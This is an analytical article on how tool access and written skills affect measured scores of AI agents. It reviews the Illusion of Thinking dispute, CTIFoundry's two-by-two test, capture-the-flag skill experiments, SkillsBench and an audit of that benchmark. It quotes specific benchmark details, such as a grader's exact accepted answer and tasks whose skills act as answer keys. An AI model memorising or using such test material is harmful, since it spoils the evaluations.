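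A second use is to find out how an agent behaves when its tools stop working. A company might want to know what its customer-service agent will say if the order database goes down. The evaluator should leave the description of the database in the prompt and make the calls fail, as would happen in a real outage. *Knowing When to Ask* took this approach in its experiment with sabotaged searches. Deleting the description would test an agent that never expected to have the database.

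No-tools tests can also show what knowledge a model has in its weights. A biosecurity evaluator might want to know whether a model can explain a dangerous procedure from memory, because blocking web searches would not stop it from doing so. Here too, a correct answer is more informative than a wrong one.

Sometimes only one tool would spoil the test. If a benchmark's answers are online, a model with web search can copy them. The evaluator can block web access and leave the model a calculator or an offline code interpreter. Removing every tool would also prevent copying, but it would add arithmetic errors that the test isn't meant to measure.

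Finally, researchers may want to study how well a model reasons without outside computation. They have good reason to remove tools in this case, because a tool would do part of the work they want to observe. They still have to be careful about what they conclude from a failure, as a dispute in 2025 showed.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size. The models had to list every move in text and could not run code. A simulator checked each move, and only one of the puzzles, Blocks World, required the shortest solution.

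| Puzzle | Task | Where accuracy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 7 or 8 disks (at least 127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping | 4 checkers of each colour (at least 24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
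| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

On small puzzles, models without extended reasoning matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token budget left. On two of the puzzles, the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models may face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises.

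Critics replied that the test had caused the collapse. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, three researchers at Pfizer, argued in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025) that, among other problems, some solutions were too long for the token limit. A Hanoi puzzle with $n$ disks needs at least $2^n - 1$ moves, and they estimate that each move takes 8 tokens to write. With 13 disks, the shortest solution has 8,191 moves and needs about 65,500 tokens, which is more than the limit.

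This is right about 13 disks, but the models also failed with far fewer. The solution for 8 disks takes only about 2,000 tokens, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and kept their conclusion. They also removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Other critics had noticed that some of these were impossible, because six pairs cannot cross in a boat with three seats.

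Khan and colleagues also argue that small errors add up. Even a model that gets 99.99% of its moves right would complete the 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time, because $0.9999^{8191} \approx 0.44$. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the smaller puzzles well. A model that usually slips around move 40 would complete the 31 moves of the 5-disk puzzle only about half the time, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. Its error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

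In the most important reply, Khan and colleagues gave the models a tool. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, on River Crossing. Working in text, it failed with five pairs and a three-seat boat, and in some runs it called solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, it solved the five-pair puzzle by writing a program that searched the possible crossings. It also solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat.

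The five-pair result is the cleaner comparison because the puzzle was the same in both conditions. The 20-pair puzzle has an easy solution despite its size. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across, without ever separating an actor from the right agent. Shojaee and colleagues had given a similar reason for leaving out such puzzles, saying that a four-seat boat changes the structure of the problem. Khan and colleagues also describe individual conversations rather than success rates, so their experiment shows that o4-mini can solve these puzzles with Python but not how reliably.

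Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) reran Apple's puzzles more systematically in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, using pairs of reasoning and ordinary models. In one condition, the model wrote a program and a Python interpreter ran it. In another, the model had a scratchpad, which let it write part of the solution, note the current state and continue in a new response. The scratchpad gets around the output limit without doing any computation for the model, so it can help show whether the obstacle was the output limit or the computation.

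One study reports that with tools, reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at every level of difficulty, with large gains on River Crossing and Blocks World. Both kinds of model still failed on some puzzles. The tool conditions also included extra instructions, and the scratchpad came with solved examples written by people, so the gains do not come from the tools alone.

Shojaee and colleagues measured whether a model can find a solution and carry out every step in text within a fixed budget, while Khan and colleagues measured whether it can solve the puzzle when a computer carries out the steps. Both groups think that carrying out the steps is a major weakness, because the models failed even when they were given the method. Shojaee and colleagues count this as a limit of reasoning, while Khan and colleagues call it a limit of execution.

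### Do the tools belong to the system?

Shojaee and colleagues defend leaving out tools by arguing that tools make an AI system more helpful and raise its scores but do not improve its reasoning. This objection applies to the whole argument about under-elicitation. They compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand because the teacher, who already knows the answer, wants to find out whether they understand the method. On this view, the model should get no credit for the interpreter's work, which belongs to the system as a whole.

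The objection is sound if the question is about reasoning in text. It does not justify leaving tools out of an inability safety case, because the harm would come from the model and its tools together. For example, an agent with a shell could cause a bank to lose money even if the model could not do so alone.

Success with a tool can reveal something about the model. Shojaee and colleagues say that allowing tools would tell them nothing about how well a model understands a problem, since standard programs for these puzzles are probably in its training data. But if the interpreter supplied all of the ability, any model that could call it should do equally well. Khan and colleagues gave the same tool to o4-mini and to GPT-4o, which lacks extended reasoning. Both solved the puzzles with up to five pairs, but with 20 pairs GPT-4o ran a flawed plan and did not notice that its solution broke the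 rules. o4-mini also began with a flawed plan, but it tested the plan in Python, found that it failed and switched to one that worked. Since both had the same tool, the difference probably comes from the models, although one documented case for each is thin evidence.

A model's failure at a long calculation in text is a poor guide to what it can do with an interpreter. Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code or coordinate several tools. But writing a short program that repeats a rule is a different task from applying the rule hundreds of times without error, and a model can be much better at one than the other. On the five-pair puzzle, for example, o4-mini failed in text and then wrote a working search program.

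The claim that tools leave reasoning no stronger has better support. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compares models with and without a code interpreter and finds that the interpreter raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 points. But the models with the interpreter often reasoned less deeply in text, and their reasoning became less coherent the more often they called it. Some of this may be harmless, since a model that has computed a result has less to explain. The decline matters when the task is to prove something, because a program that checks the first thousand cases can point to the right answer without showing why it is right. A user who only needs the answer would still be right to prefer the model with the interpreter, but a researcher assessing the proof would learn little from the higher score.

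## How does the choice of tools distort the measured gain from a skill?

Leaving out tools can distort the measured value of a skill as well as a model. An evaluator measures what a skill adds by comparing runs with and without it, and the result depends on which tools the agent has and whether both sets of runs use the same ones.

Let $Y(t,s)$ be an agent's average score with toolset $t$, where $s$ is 1 if the agent has the skill and 0 if it doesn't. The model, the tasks, the budget and the grader stay the same. The skill's gain with toolset $t$ is

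$$G(t) = Y(t,1) - Y(t,0)$$

Now take a poor toolset ($t=0$), which may be empty or contain a few basic tools, and a rich one ($t=1$). The interaction is the difference between the skill's gains with the two toolsets:

$$I = G(1) - G(0) = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

The formula is symmetric in skill and tools, so $I$ is also the amount by which the skill changes the gain from the richer tools. If $I$ is positive, the skill and the richer tools together add more than the sum of their separate gains. If $I$ is negative, each partly replaces the other. If $I$ is zero, the skill adds the same amount with either toolset.

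### Three errors

In the spreadsheet example, the agent solved 30 of 100 tasks in bare prompting and 60 with a shell and an auditing skill. Suppose it would solve 55 with only the shell and 32 with only the skill, pasted into the prompt. An evaluator who compares the 60 with the 30 has changed two things at once:

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = G(1) + \big[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the gain from the shell alone, which is 25 tasks. The skill adds only 5 to an agent that already has the shell, so an evaluator who credits the skill with all 30 reports six times its actual gain. If the tools lower the score, as all three open-source harnesses did for Qwen, the bracketed term is negative and the same comparison understates the skill's gain.

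*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this mistake in general terms. A single comparison between an "agent" and a "baseline" measures the combined effect of several features, but the whole effect is credited to the one named in the label. *XSkill* (2026), which gives a model written skills and lessons from past attempts, shows how large the error can be on a benchmark of image tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scores 9.58 points above the model without tools, but only 5.14 points above the same model with tools. The paper reports both differences, but a reader who takes the larger one as the value of the skills and lessons credits them with 4.44 points that came from the tools.

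Using the same tools on both sides removes this error, but the evaluator can still choose the wrong tools. If customers will use the skill with a shell, the gain that matters is $G(1)$. A test with bare prompting measures $G(0)$, which equals $G(1) - I$. When the skill and the tools depend on each other, $I$ is positive and the test understates the gain. In the spreadsheet example, the measured gain is 2 tasks instead of 5. When the tools can replace the skill, $I$ is negative and the test overstates the gain.

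The measured gain from the same skill can vary with the toolsets the evaluator compares. Suppose an agent has to find wrong totals in 100 order files, and a skill includes a warning that the prices contain pound signs, which crash a simple program.

| Tools | Solved without the skill | Solved with the skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| One program, whose output the agent never sees | 40 | 75 | +35 |
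| Code interpreter that returns output | 85 | 88 | +3 |

Without tools, the warning is nearly useless because no program runs. When the agent can submit one program without feedback, the warning prevents many crashes. With an interpreter, the agent sees the error message and fixes the program on its own, so the warning mostly saves it one failed attempt. The interaction is +34 between the first two rows and −32 between the last two. Anyone who says a skill "complements" or "replaces" tools therefore has to name both toolsets.

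### The two-by-two test in CTIFoundry

In *CTIFoundry*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with each of two toolsets, with and without a skill. The agent answers questions for analysts who track computer threats, using 321 reports by security companies and four public catalogues, which list software vulnerabilities, the types of weakness behind them, attack patterns and attackers' techniques. The catalogues refer to one another. For example, a vulnerability's entry often names the type of weakness that caused it.

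With the poorer toolset, the agent has a shell and the whole collection as text files. The richer one replaces the shell with seven "typed" tools, each built for one job, such as searching a catalogue or following an official cross-reference. The skill is a written playbook for each kind of task, explaining where to look first and how to check a possible answer. The model (OpenAI's gpt-5.4), the harness and the limit of 20 steps stay the same.

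The questions come from the benchmark in *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and cover nine tasks. Six ask for catalogue entries and use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong answers and missing ones. In the other three, the agent writes a summary, and gpt-5.4, the same model that runs the agent, grades it. The overall score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores.

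| Overall score | Without the skill | With the skill | Gain from the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 0.610 | 0.672 | +0.062 |
| Typed tools | 0.746 | 0.829 | +0.083 |
| Gain from the typed tools | +0.136 | +0.157 | |

The skill adds 0.062 or 0.083, depending on the tools. Comparing the complete system with the shell agent and crediting the skill with the whole difference would give a gain of 0.219, but 0.136 of that comes from the typed tools alone.

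The paper's headline makes the opposite mistake by attributing the rise from 0.610 to 0.829 solely to a change in the operations the agent uses to access the data. The agent also received the skill. In the paper's own two-by-two test, the typed tools alone raised the score to 0.746.

The "neither" condition still has a shell, so 0.610 is not a no-tools score, and a real no-tools score could be very different. *CTIConnect* also tested models that answered from memory, and GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.09 on the ATD task and 0.64 on the VCA task. The shell agent in *CTIFoundry* scored 0.317 on ATD and 0.497 on VCA. The models and prompts differ, so the gaps between these scores don't measure the shell's effect. But they suggest that the shell helps a lot on ATD and may not help at all on VCA. What the skill would add in bare prompting is also unknown, because no agent in *CTIFoundry*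 worked without tools.

### Task by task

The overall gains of 0.062 and 0.083 are close together, but the gains on single tasks are not.

| Task | What the agent has to find | Skill's gain with shell | Skill's gain with typed tools | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCM | The weakness behind a vulnerability | +0.162 | +0.190 | +0.028 |
| WIM | A vulnerability with a given weakness | 0.000 | −0.064 | −0.064 |
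| ATD | The technique that matches an attack pattern | +0.033 | +0.400 | +0.367 |
| ESD | The attack pattern that exploits a weakness | +0.075 | −0.025 | −0.100 |
| ATA | The technique a report describes | +0.100 | +0.080 | −0.020 |
| VCA | The weakness a report describes | +0.153 | +0.075 | −0.078 |
| CSC | The timeline of a campaign | +0.031 | +0.043 | +0.012 |
| TAP | The profile of a group | +0.012 | +0.015 | +0.003 |
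| MLA | The history of a malicious program | −0.003 | +0.026 | +0.029 |

ATD is the clearest case of a skill and tools that depend on each other. The question paraphrases an entry in the catalogue of attack patterns without naming it, and the agent must find the matching entry in the catalogue of techniques. The playbook's advice is to find the original entry first and follow its official cross-reference. Without this advice, the agent with typed tools tended to search the catalogue of techniques directly and choose a plausible but wrong entry. The advice raised its score from 0.600 to 1.000.

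With the shell, the same playbook raised the score from 0.317 to 0.350. An evaluator who tested it only with the shell would conclude that it barely helps on ATD, although it raises the score twelve times as much with the typed tools.

On VCA, the agent reads a passage from a report and names the weakness it describes. No cross-reference gives the answer, so the agent has to compare the passage with the catalogue's definitions. The skill adds 0.153 with the shell and 0.075 with the typed tools. A test with the shell would therefore overstate the skill's gain for an agent with the typed tools by about a factor of two.

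This example is much weaker than ATD because it rests on so few questions. Cheng, Li and colleagues do not report how many questions each task has in this test. The full benchmark has 261 for ATD and 220 for VCA, but they used 161 and 129 of these in a separate test, leaving about 100 and 90 for this one. The reported scores suggest even fewer. On WIM, 0.723 and 0.660 match 34 and 31 correct answers out of 47, and the ATD and VCA scores would fit about 40 questions each.

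If ATD had 40 questions, the skill added about 16 correct answers with the typed tools and one with the shell, a difference very unlikely to be chance. On VCA, it added the equivalent of six with the shell and three with the typed tools, and three answers can easily change from one run to the next. The paper reports no repeated runs or intervals for this test. The complete system scored 0.625 on these VCA questions but 0.500 on the other 129, a larger gap than the one between the skill's two gains on VCA.

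On ESD, a ceiling effect can look like the tools replacing the skill. The typed tools alone score 0.975, so the skill could add at most 0.025, however good its advice. With the shell, the score had far more room to rise, and the skill added 0.075.

The paper calls the overall result "super-additive" because the joint gain of 0.219 exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 0.062 and 0.136, by 0.021. This difference, called the interaction, is positive only because of one task, ATD. The average interaction over the other eight tasks is about −0.024. Both figures are small enough to be chance, since an interaction combines the random errors of four scores. A gain combines the errors of only two, so if the errors are independent and about equal, an evaluator needs twice as many runs per condition to measure an interaction as precisely as a gain.

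The playbook for ATD tells the agent to call the typed tools by name, which an agent with only a shell does not have. The cross-references are also in the text files, so a playbook that explained how to find them with shell commands might have helped the shell agent more. The interaction of +0.367 therefore applies to this wording of the skill, and may overstate how much the skill's method depends on the typed tools.

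The typed tools also come with descriptions of when to use each one, and with standing instructions to look up names first and to prefer official records to the agent's own inferences. The "tools only" agent therefore already has some of the playbook's advice, which probably reduces the skill's measured gain with those tools.

A skill can save effort even on tasks where it doesn't improve accuracy, but the score leaves out this benefit. With the typed tools, the skill cut the average number of calls per question from 4.53 to 3.68.

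### Skills that need something to run them

Many skills include scripts, and a test without tools to run them cannot measure their value. Suppose the auditing skill contains a page of advice and a script that recomputes every total in a spreadsheet. In bare prompting, the evaluator can paste both into the prompt, but the model can only use the script by working through each step in text, which is the long calculation the script was meant to avoid. The test then measures only the advice, so a gain of zero is not evidence that the script is useless.

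The gain could even be negative, because the script takes up space in the prompt and the model may invent the script's output, as the models in *The Reasoning Trap* did with missing tools. Even with a code interpreter, the model may lack a library or file that the script needs.

Some skills can't be cleanly separated from tools. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate skills, compares two systems that learn routines for using websites. Agent Workflow Memory gives the agent its routines as text. Agent Skill Induction turns them into programs that the agent can call, so each new skill is also a new tool. For a skill of this kind, $Y(0,1)$ has no clear meaning if the poor toolset is meant to be empty. The evaluator has to decide whether the skill's programs count as tools, and report that decision.

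An agent usually needs a tool to open a skill, even one without scripts. In the common format, the agent first sees only a name and a short description, and loads the rest if it seems relevant. Zhang therefore separates several events that a single measured gain combines: the agent sees that a skill exists, loads it, follows it, and succeeds or fails. Changing the tools can alter the gain at any of these points. For example, it might stop the agent from loading the skill, even though the advice inside is as good as before.

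*VISUALSKILL* (2026) tested how the choice of tool affects an agent's use of skills that contain screenshots as well as text. The agents operated a computer's graphical interface. One had a dedicated tool that returned a topic's text and all its pictures together. The other had the same skill files but only a general tool for reading files, so it had to make an extra call to see each picture. The agent with the dedicated tool saw 7.9 pictures per task, about ten times as many as the other agent, and kept consulting the skill later into the task. The other agent usually skipped the pictures, which contained most of the knowledge about the interface. An agent may therefore make little use of a skill because of the tool it has for opening it.

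Some skills teach an agent to use its tools properly. A test with bare prompting would miss this benefit because the agent makes no tool calls. In *XSkill*, the share of tool executions that ended in an error fell from 29.9% to 15.3% when the agent had skills, and errors from calling a tool by the wrong name fell from 16 to 2.

### Tools that do the skill's work

Conversely, good tools may make a skill unnecessary. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as a general explanation of why skills help in some fields and not in others. The paper reanalyses an experiment on capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises where a solver proves success by finding a hidden piece of text.

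The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking and a fixed set of security tools that returned their results in a strict format. Only the amount of written guidance changed. The agent attempted 15 challenges three times with each version of the guidance, for 180 runs in all.

| Guidance | Length (tokens) | Solved, of 45 | Success rate (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the tool definitions | 591 | 35 | 77.8 | 20.1 |
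| Lessons from earlier attempts | 12,865 | 37 | 82.2 | 19.1 |
| Templates and a working procedure | 17,253 | 38 | 84.4 | 18.5 |
| Everything combined | 36,001 | 39 | 86.7 | 17.1 |

The fullest guidance added 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from −6.8 to 24.6, so the true effect could be slightly harmful, zero or large. The interval includes 16.2 points, the average gain in SkillsBench, a large benchmark of skills. The interval is approximate because it treats the 45 runs in each condition as independent, although they are three attempts at each of the same 15 challenges.

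An experiment of this size had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. If the true success rates were 77.8% and 86.7%, an evaluator would need roughly 290 independent runs per condition for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The paper's title claims more than its data support, though its text states that the experiment does not show that the effect is zero.

The documents also differed from ordinary skills. They predated the skill format, and the agent received all of them at the start instead of opening what it needed. The extra guidance may have distracted it in places. On one kind of challenge, the agent succeeded in one of three attempts with the fullest set and in two of three with only the templates, though three attempts are too few to show whether the extra guidance hurt.

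#### The feedback hypothesis

Chacko and colleagues suggest that tool feedback replaces the guidance in a skill. A skill might warn the agent about a common mistake, but if the tools report that mistake clearly and at once, the agent can correct it without the skill. They expect skills to add less when the same action always has the same result, when results arrive in a structured form, and when they arrive quickly. In the notation above, they predict that $G(t)$ falls as the feedback from $t$ improves, so $I$ should be negative.

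They offer three predictions:

- In a given field, skills should add more if raw shell output replaces the structured results.
- Skills should add less on tasks where the agent learns at once whether it has succeeded.
- Guidance should help when it supplies something the tools cannot, such as the conventions of a field, and do harm when it contradicts what the tools report.

The experiment tests none of these, because every run had the same tools and the same rich feedback. It provides an imprecise estimate of $G(1)$ and no estimate of $G(0)$ to compare it with. The authors propose an experiment that would fill this gap by crossing two levels of feedback with several amounts of guidance.

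They also acknowledge a rival explanation, that the agent had little room to improve. It already solved 77.8% of the challenges without guidance, so no skill could have added more than 22.2 points. The fullest guidance removed four of the ten failures, which would be a substantial effect if it were real. They contrast their result with the gains of more than 40 points that SkillsBench reports in healthcare and manufacturing, but gains that large were impossible here. Harder challenges would help separate the two explanations. If the agent solved only 30% without guidance and the skills still added little, limited room to improve could not be the reason.

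*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) already treats the hypothesis as established, citing the experiment as proof that skills matter less where feedback is rich. It also gives the experiment's size as more than 120 tasks. The experiment had 15 challenges and did not vary the feedback, which such a proof would require.

#### Other evidence on replacement

*LH-Bench* (2026) hints that a harness can provide some of the same benefit as a skill. Agents in three harnesses turned website designs into code, with and without an expert's written procedure, and each agent had the same tools in both conditions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the procedure raised the average score by 0.87 in Codex, 0.15 in Claude Code and 0.05 in Gemini CLI. The paper suggests that Gemini CLI already repeats and checks its work, which partly makes up for the missing procedure. Without the procedure, Codex mostly failed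 to preview its pages and improve them.

This fits the idea of replacement, but it is based on seven pairs of runs across all three harnesses. The harnesses also normally run different companies' models, so a difference between harnesses may come from the model.

*CTIFoundry* comes closer to testing the first prediction of Chacko and colleagues, since it compares a raw shell with structured tools on the same tasks. Overall, the skill added slightly more with the structured tools, the reverse of what they predict, though the difference could be due to chance. On ATD, the skill added far more with the structured tools. Across the other eight tasks it added slightly less, as expected if the tools replace the skill, but one of those tasks, ESD, had almost no room left for the skill to help.

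Even so, this is not a fair test of the hypothesis. The playbooks refer to the structured tools by name, which favours the skill in that condition. The agent also can't learn from either toolset whether its final answer is right, whereas a capture-the-flag agent knows as soon as it finds the hidden text. A cleaner experiment would give the agent the same operations in both conditions, change only how much their output reveals about mistakes, and use a skill whose instructions work equally well in both.

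## What do published skill benchmarks hold fixed?

Unlike *CTIFoundry*, which varied the tools, the larger skill benchmarks give an agent one toolset and compare its results with and without a skill, so each measures the skill's gain for that toolset only. The best-known, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has 87 tasks from eight fields, each with skills that people had already written. Its tasks include using river records to find stations at risk of flooding and building pivot tables in a spreadsheet.

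The researchers tested 18 pairings of a model with a harness, both with and without skills. Every run started in a fresh container, an isolated computing environment with the task's files and programs. The agent received the same instructions in both conditions, and a script checked the result. In the skills condition, the container also held the skills for that task, which the agent had to notice and open without being told. Each pairing tried each task three times per condition, for 9,396 runs in all.

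On average, skills raised the share of successful runs from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 pairings improved. The smallest gain was 4.1 points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and the largest was 25.7 points (GLM 5.1), both in the open-source harness OpenHands.

All four harnesses give the agent a terminal, so it could already run programs and edit files. The 33.9% is therefore not a no-tools score. In the notation of the previous section, SkillsBench estimates $G(1)$ but not $G(0)$.

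The choice of tasks and skills also affects the average. Reviewers tried candidate tasks with and without skills and rejected those where the results did not differ measurably. They also chose unusually good skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills generally. The 16.6-point average therefore applies to good skills on tasks where skills make a difference. A typical skill on a typical task would probably add less.

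Even with the same container and harness, adding a skill changed other conditions too. Claude Opus 4.7 used about 4.3 million tokens per run in Claude Code without skills and 6.4 million with them. In OpenHands, adding skills reduced its token use from 1.8 to 1.1 million. Lower use can itself be a benefit. In *LH-Bench*, an expert's procedure cut the average cost of a Claude Code run from $6.45 to $3.75. But when use rises, part of the gain may come from working longer. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a skill adds text to the model's input, and suggest a control with irrelevant text of the same length.

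A fixed condition can still favour one side. According to the run settings, the harness dropped the oldest turns once a conversation passed 8,000 tokens, so a long skill might disappear before the agent had finished using it. Tasks with the longest skill documents gained only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for those with the shortest. Li and colleagues conclude that focused skills work better than exhaustive ones, but the token limit may have contributed to the gap, and the group with the longest documents has only five tasks.

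### How the baseline changes the gain

A skill cannot add 30 points to an agent that already solves 80% of its tasks. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalised gain, which is the gain divided by the room left for improvement:

$$g = \frac{P_{\text{skill}} - P_{\text{none}}}{1 - P_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{skill}}$ and $P_{\text{none}}$ are the success rates with and without skills. Rises from 20% to 60% and from 80% to 90% both have a normalised gain of 50%, since each removes half of the failures. The average over the 18 pairings is 25.5%.

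Three models ran in two harnesses each, their developer's own and OpenHands.

| Model and harness | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Gain (points) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | 19.7 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
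| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.8 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenHands | 33.8 | 52.8 | 19.0 | 28.7 |

With skills, GPT-5.5 does almost equally well in both harnesses. Its gain is 3.9 points larger in Codex because its baseline is lower there. Someone who chose a harness by the size of the gain would pick Codex, although the agent solves slightly more tasks in OpenHands. Opus, by contrast, has baselines within a point of each other, and its gains differ because with skills it does 8 points better in Claude Code than in the other harness.

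Normalising does not remove the effect of the baseline. If GPT-5.5 had ended at 67% in both harnesses, its normalised gains would still have been 38% in Codex and 32% in OpenHands. The measure compares two agents fairly only if a skill removes the same fraction of failures whatever the starting point, which is an assumption. It also treats losses and gains differently, since a fall from 90% to 80% is a normalised gain of −100%, while no improvement can exceed +100%.

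These differences are also uncertain. The 95% intervals around the scores extend about 6 points either way, so the 4.7-point gap between GPT-5.5's baselines could be due to chance.

How often the agents opened the skills may explain part of the pattern for Gemini. It opened a skill written for the task in 90% of its runs in Gemini CLI but in only 54% in OpenHands. It succeeded in 68.7% of the OpenHands runs where it opened one, so it must have succeeded in about 34% of the rest, which is almost exactly its score without skills. This is only suggestive, because Gemini may have opened skills mainly on tasks where they help. The frequency of opening skills also does not explain the result for Opus, which scored lower in OpenHands than in Claude Code despite opening skills slightly more often.

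### Skills that agents wrote for themselves

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. One session studied the task and wrote a skill without solving the task, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill. Agents did worse this way than with no skill.

| Model and harness | No skill (%) | Self-written skill (%) | Skill by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
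| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

In 10 of the 12 runs that the researchers examined in Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the skill. An unread skill can hardly lower the agent's score by 11 points. If those runs are typical, the drop doesn't show that agents write harmful skills, and something else must have differed between the two conditions. Missing runs could account for only about 1 to 3 points. However, the researchers picked runs with extreme differences, so the runs may not be typical.

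In Claude Code, writing and solving happened in the same container, and on one task the writing used up the run before the agent produced an answer. Those runs also used a higher effort setting than the baseline.

Some agents read a bad skill and followed it. One skill wrongly stated that a three-dimensional scan was in millimetres, and the agent's answer was off by a factor of a thousand. The maintainers later changed the grader to accept the millimetre reading as well, so this example is not clear-cut. In the clearest success, the skill's author had worked in the same environment as the solver and listed the exact parts of a web page that needed fixing, so the skill was closer to an answer key than a general procedure.

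### An audit of the benchmark

*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) checked the prompts, graders, reference solutions and skills in SkillsBench and reanalysed 7,554 of its public runs. These runs cover 83 tasks and form 1,421 pairs, each comparing one agent's results on one task with and without skills. The average gain with skills was 18.7 points. This differs from the published 16.6 partly because the audit used an earlier release of the data, with more agents and some gaps.

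The audit found that some agents run "without skills" were still shown skills. The maintainers extracted the opening instructions from 190 OpenHands runs. In 155 of the 184 runs with skills, the instructions listed 48 skills built into OpenHands as well as the one to seven skills for the task. Four of the six runs without skills listed the same 48. The OpenHands baseline agent therefore often has a library of general skills, and an agent given task skills often has to find them among many others.

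This might be one reason why the three models in the table above gained an average of 15.3 points in OpenHands and 20.9 in their developers' harnesses, though Zhang and Long caution that three models are too few to show this. The maintainers also flagged 58 of 2,333 runs in their records because skills loaded abnormally or leaked into the no-skill condition. It is unclear whether any of these runs were in the audited sample.

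#### Grading rules that only the skill supplied

In three tasks, the grader enforced a requirement that the prompt did not mention. The skill either supplied that requirement or helped the agent meet it. Skills raised the average score on these tasks from 5.0% to 79.6%.

One task asks for the distance from an earthquake to the edge of a tectonic plate. The grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of 3,878.27 km, the distance on one flat map projection. The skill names this projection, but the prompt does not. An agent that measures the distance along the globe's surface gets about 3,553 km and fails, even if it found the right earthquake.

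Li and colleagues describe an agent that answered 3,562 km, and they attribute the error to a wrong coordinate on the plate boundary. But 3,562 km is close to the distance measured over the globe, so the agent may have used a sensible method that the grader rejects.

In another task, the agent must put formulas in a spreadsheet of protein data. The grader reads only the formulas' stored results, which some Python libraries don't calculate when they save a file. Zhang and Long gave the grader two versions of a workbook with the same 143 formulas. The version with stored results passed all six checks, and the version without them passed three. The skill includes an instruction to recalculate before saving. The third task is about floods but doesn't define a flood, and the skill supplies the counting rule and the source for the threshold.

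These tasks make up 4% of the pairs but 18% of the total gain. Without them, the average falls from 18.7 to 16.1 points, so the benchmark's main result holds. The 74.6 points are not all an artefact of grading, because recalculating a spreadsheet before saving it is useful professional knowledge and the skills contain other advice. To measure how much of the gain comes from grading, someone would have to rerun the agents with the grading rules in the prompt. Zhang and Long have written such prompts but have not run them.

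#### Whether skills made any task worse

Li and colleagues reported that agents scored lower with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, and gave explanations such as a skill leading the agent to use an unnecessarily heavy method. Zhang and Long asked whether such losses are larger than chance would produce.

Without the skill, the agent failed every attempt in 58% of the pairs, so its score could not fall. It passed every attempt in another 18%, so its score could not rise. A count of gains and losses therefore depends heavily on how hard the tasks are for the agent.

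Zhang and Long used a label-shuffling test to allow for chance. Suppose an agent solves a task once in three attempts without a skill and twice in three with it, an apparent gain of 33 percentage points. If the skill has no effect, the label "with skill" could equally go on any three of the six attempts. There are 20 ways to choose those three, and half of them give a gain of at least 33 points, so the result is no evidence of an effect.

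The researchers shuffled the labels this way within every pair, 100,000 times for each task, and compared the real average gain with those from the shuffled labels. After adjusting for the number of tasks, they found significant gains on 26 of the 83 tasks and no significant losses.

The apparent losses are unstable. On one clustering problem, skills seemed to help by 38.1 points in one batch of runs and to hurt by 28.2 points in another, although the skill files were identical. The agents and the filtering of runs differed between the batches, so chance may not be the only cause.

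The test does not show that skills are harmless. Zhang and Long estimate that, with three attempts per condition, a skill would have to lower a task's score by about 24 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Ten attempts would reduce that threshold to about 13 points.

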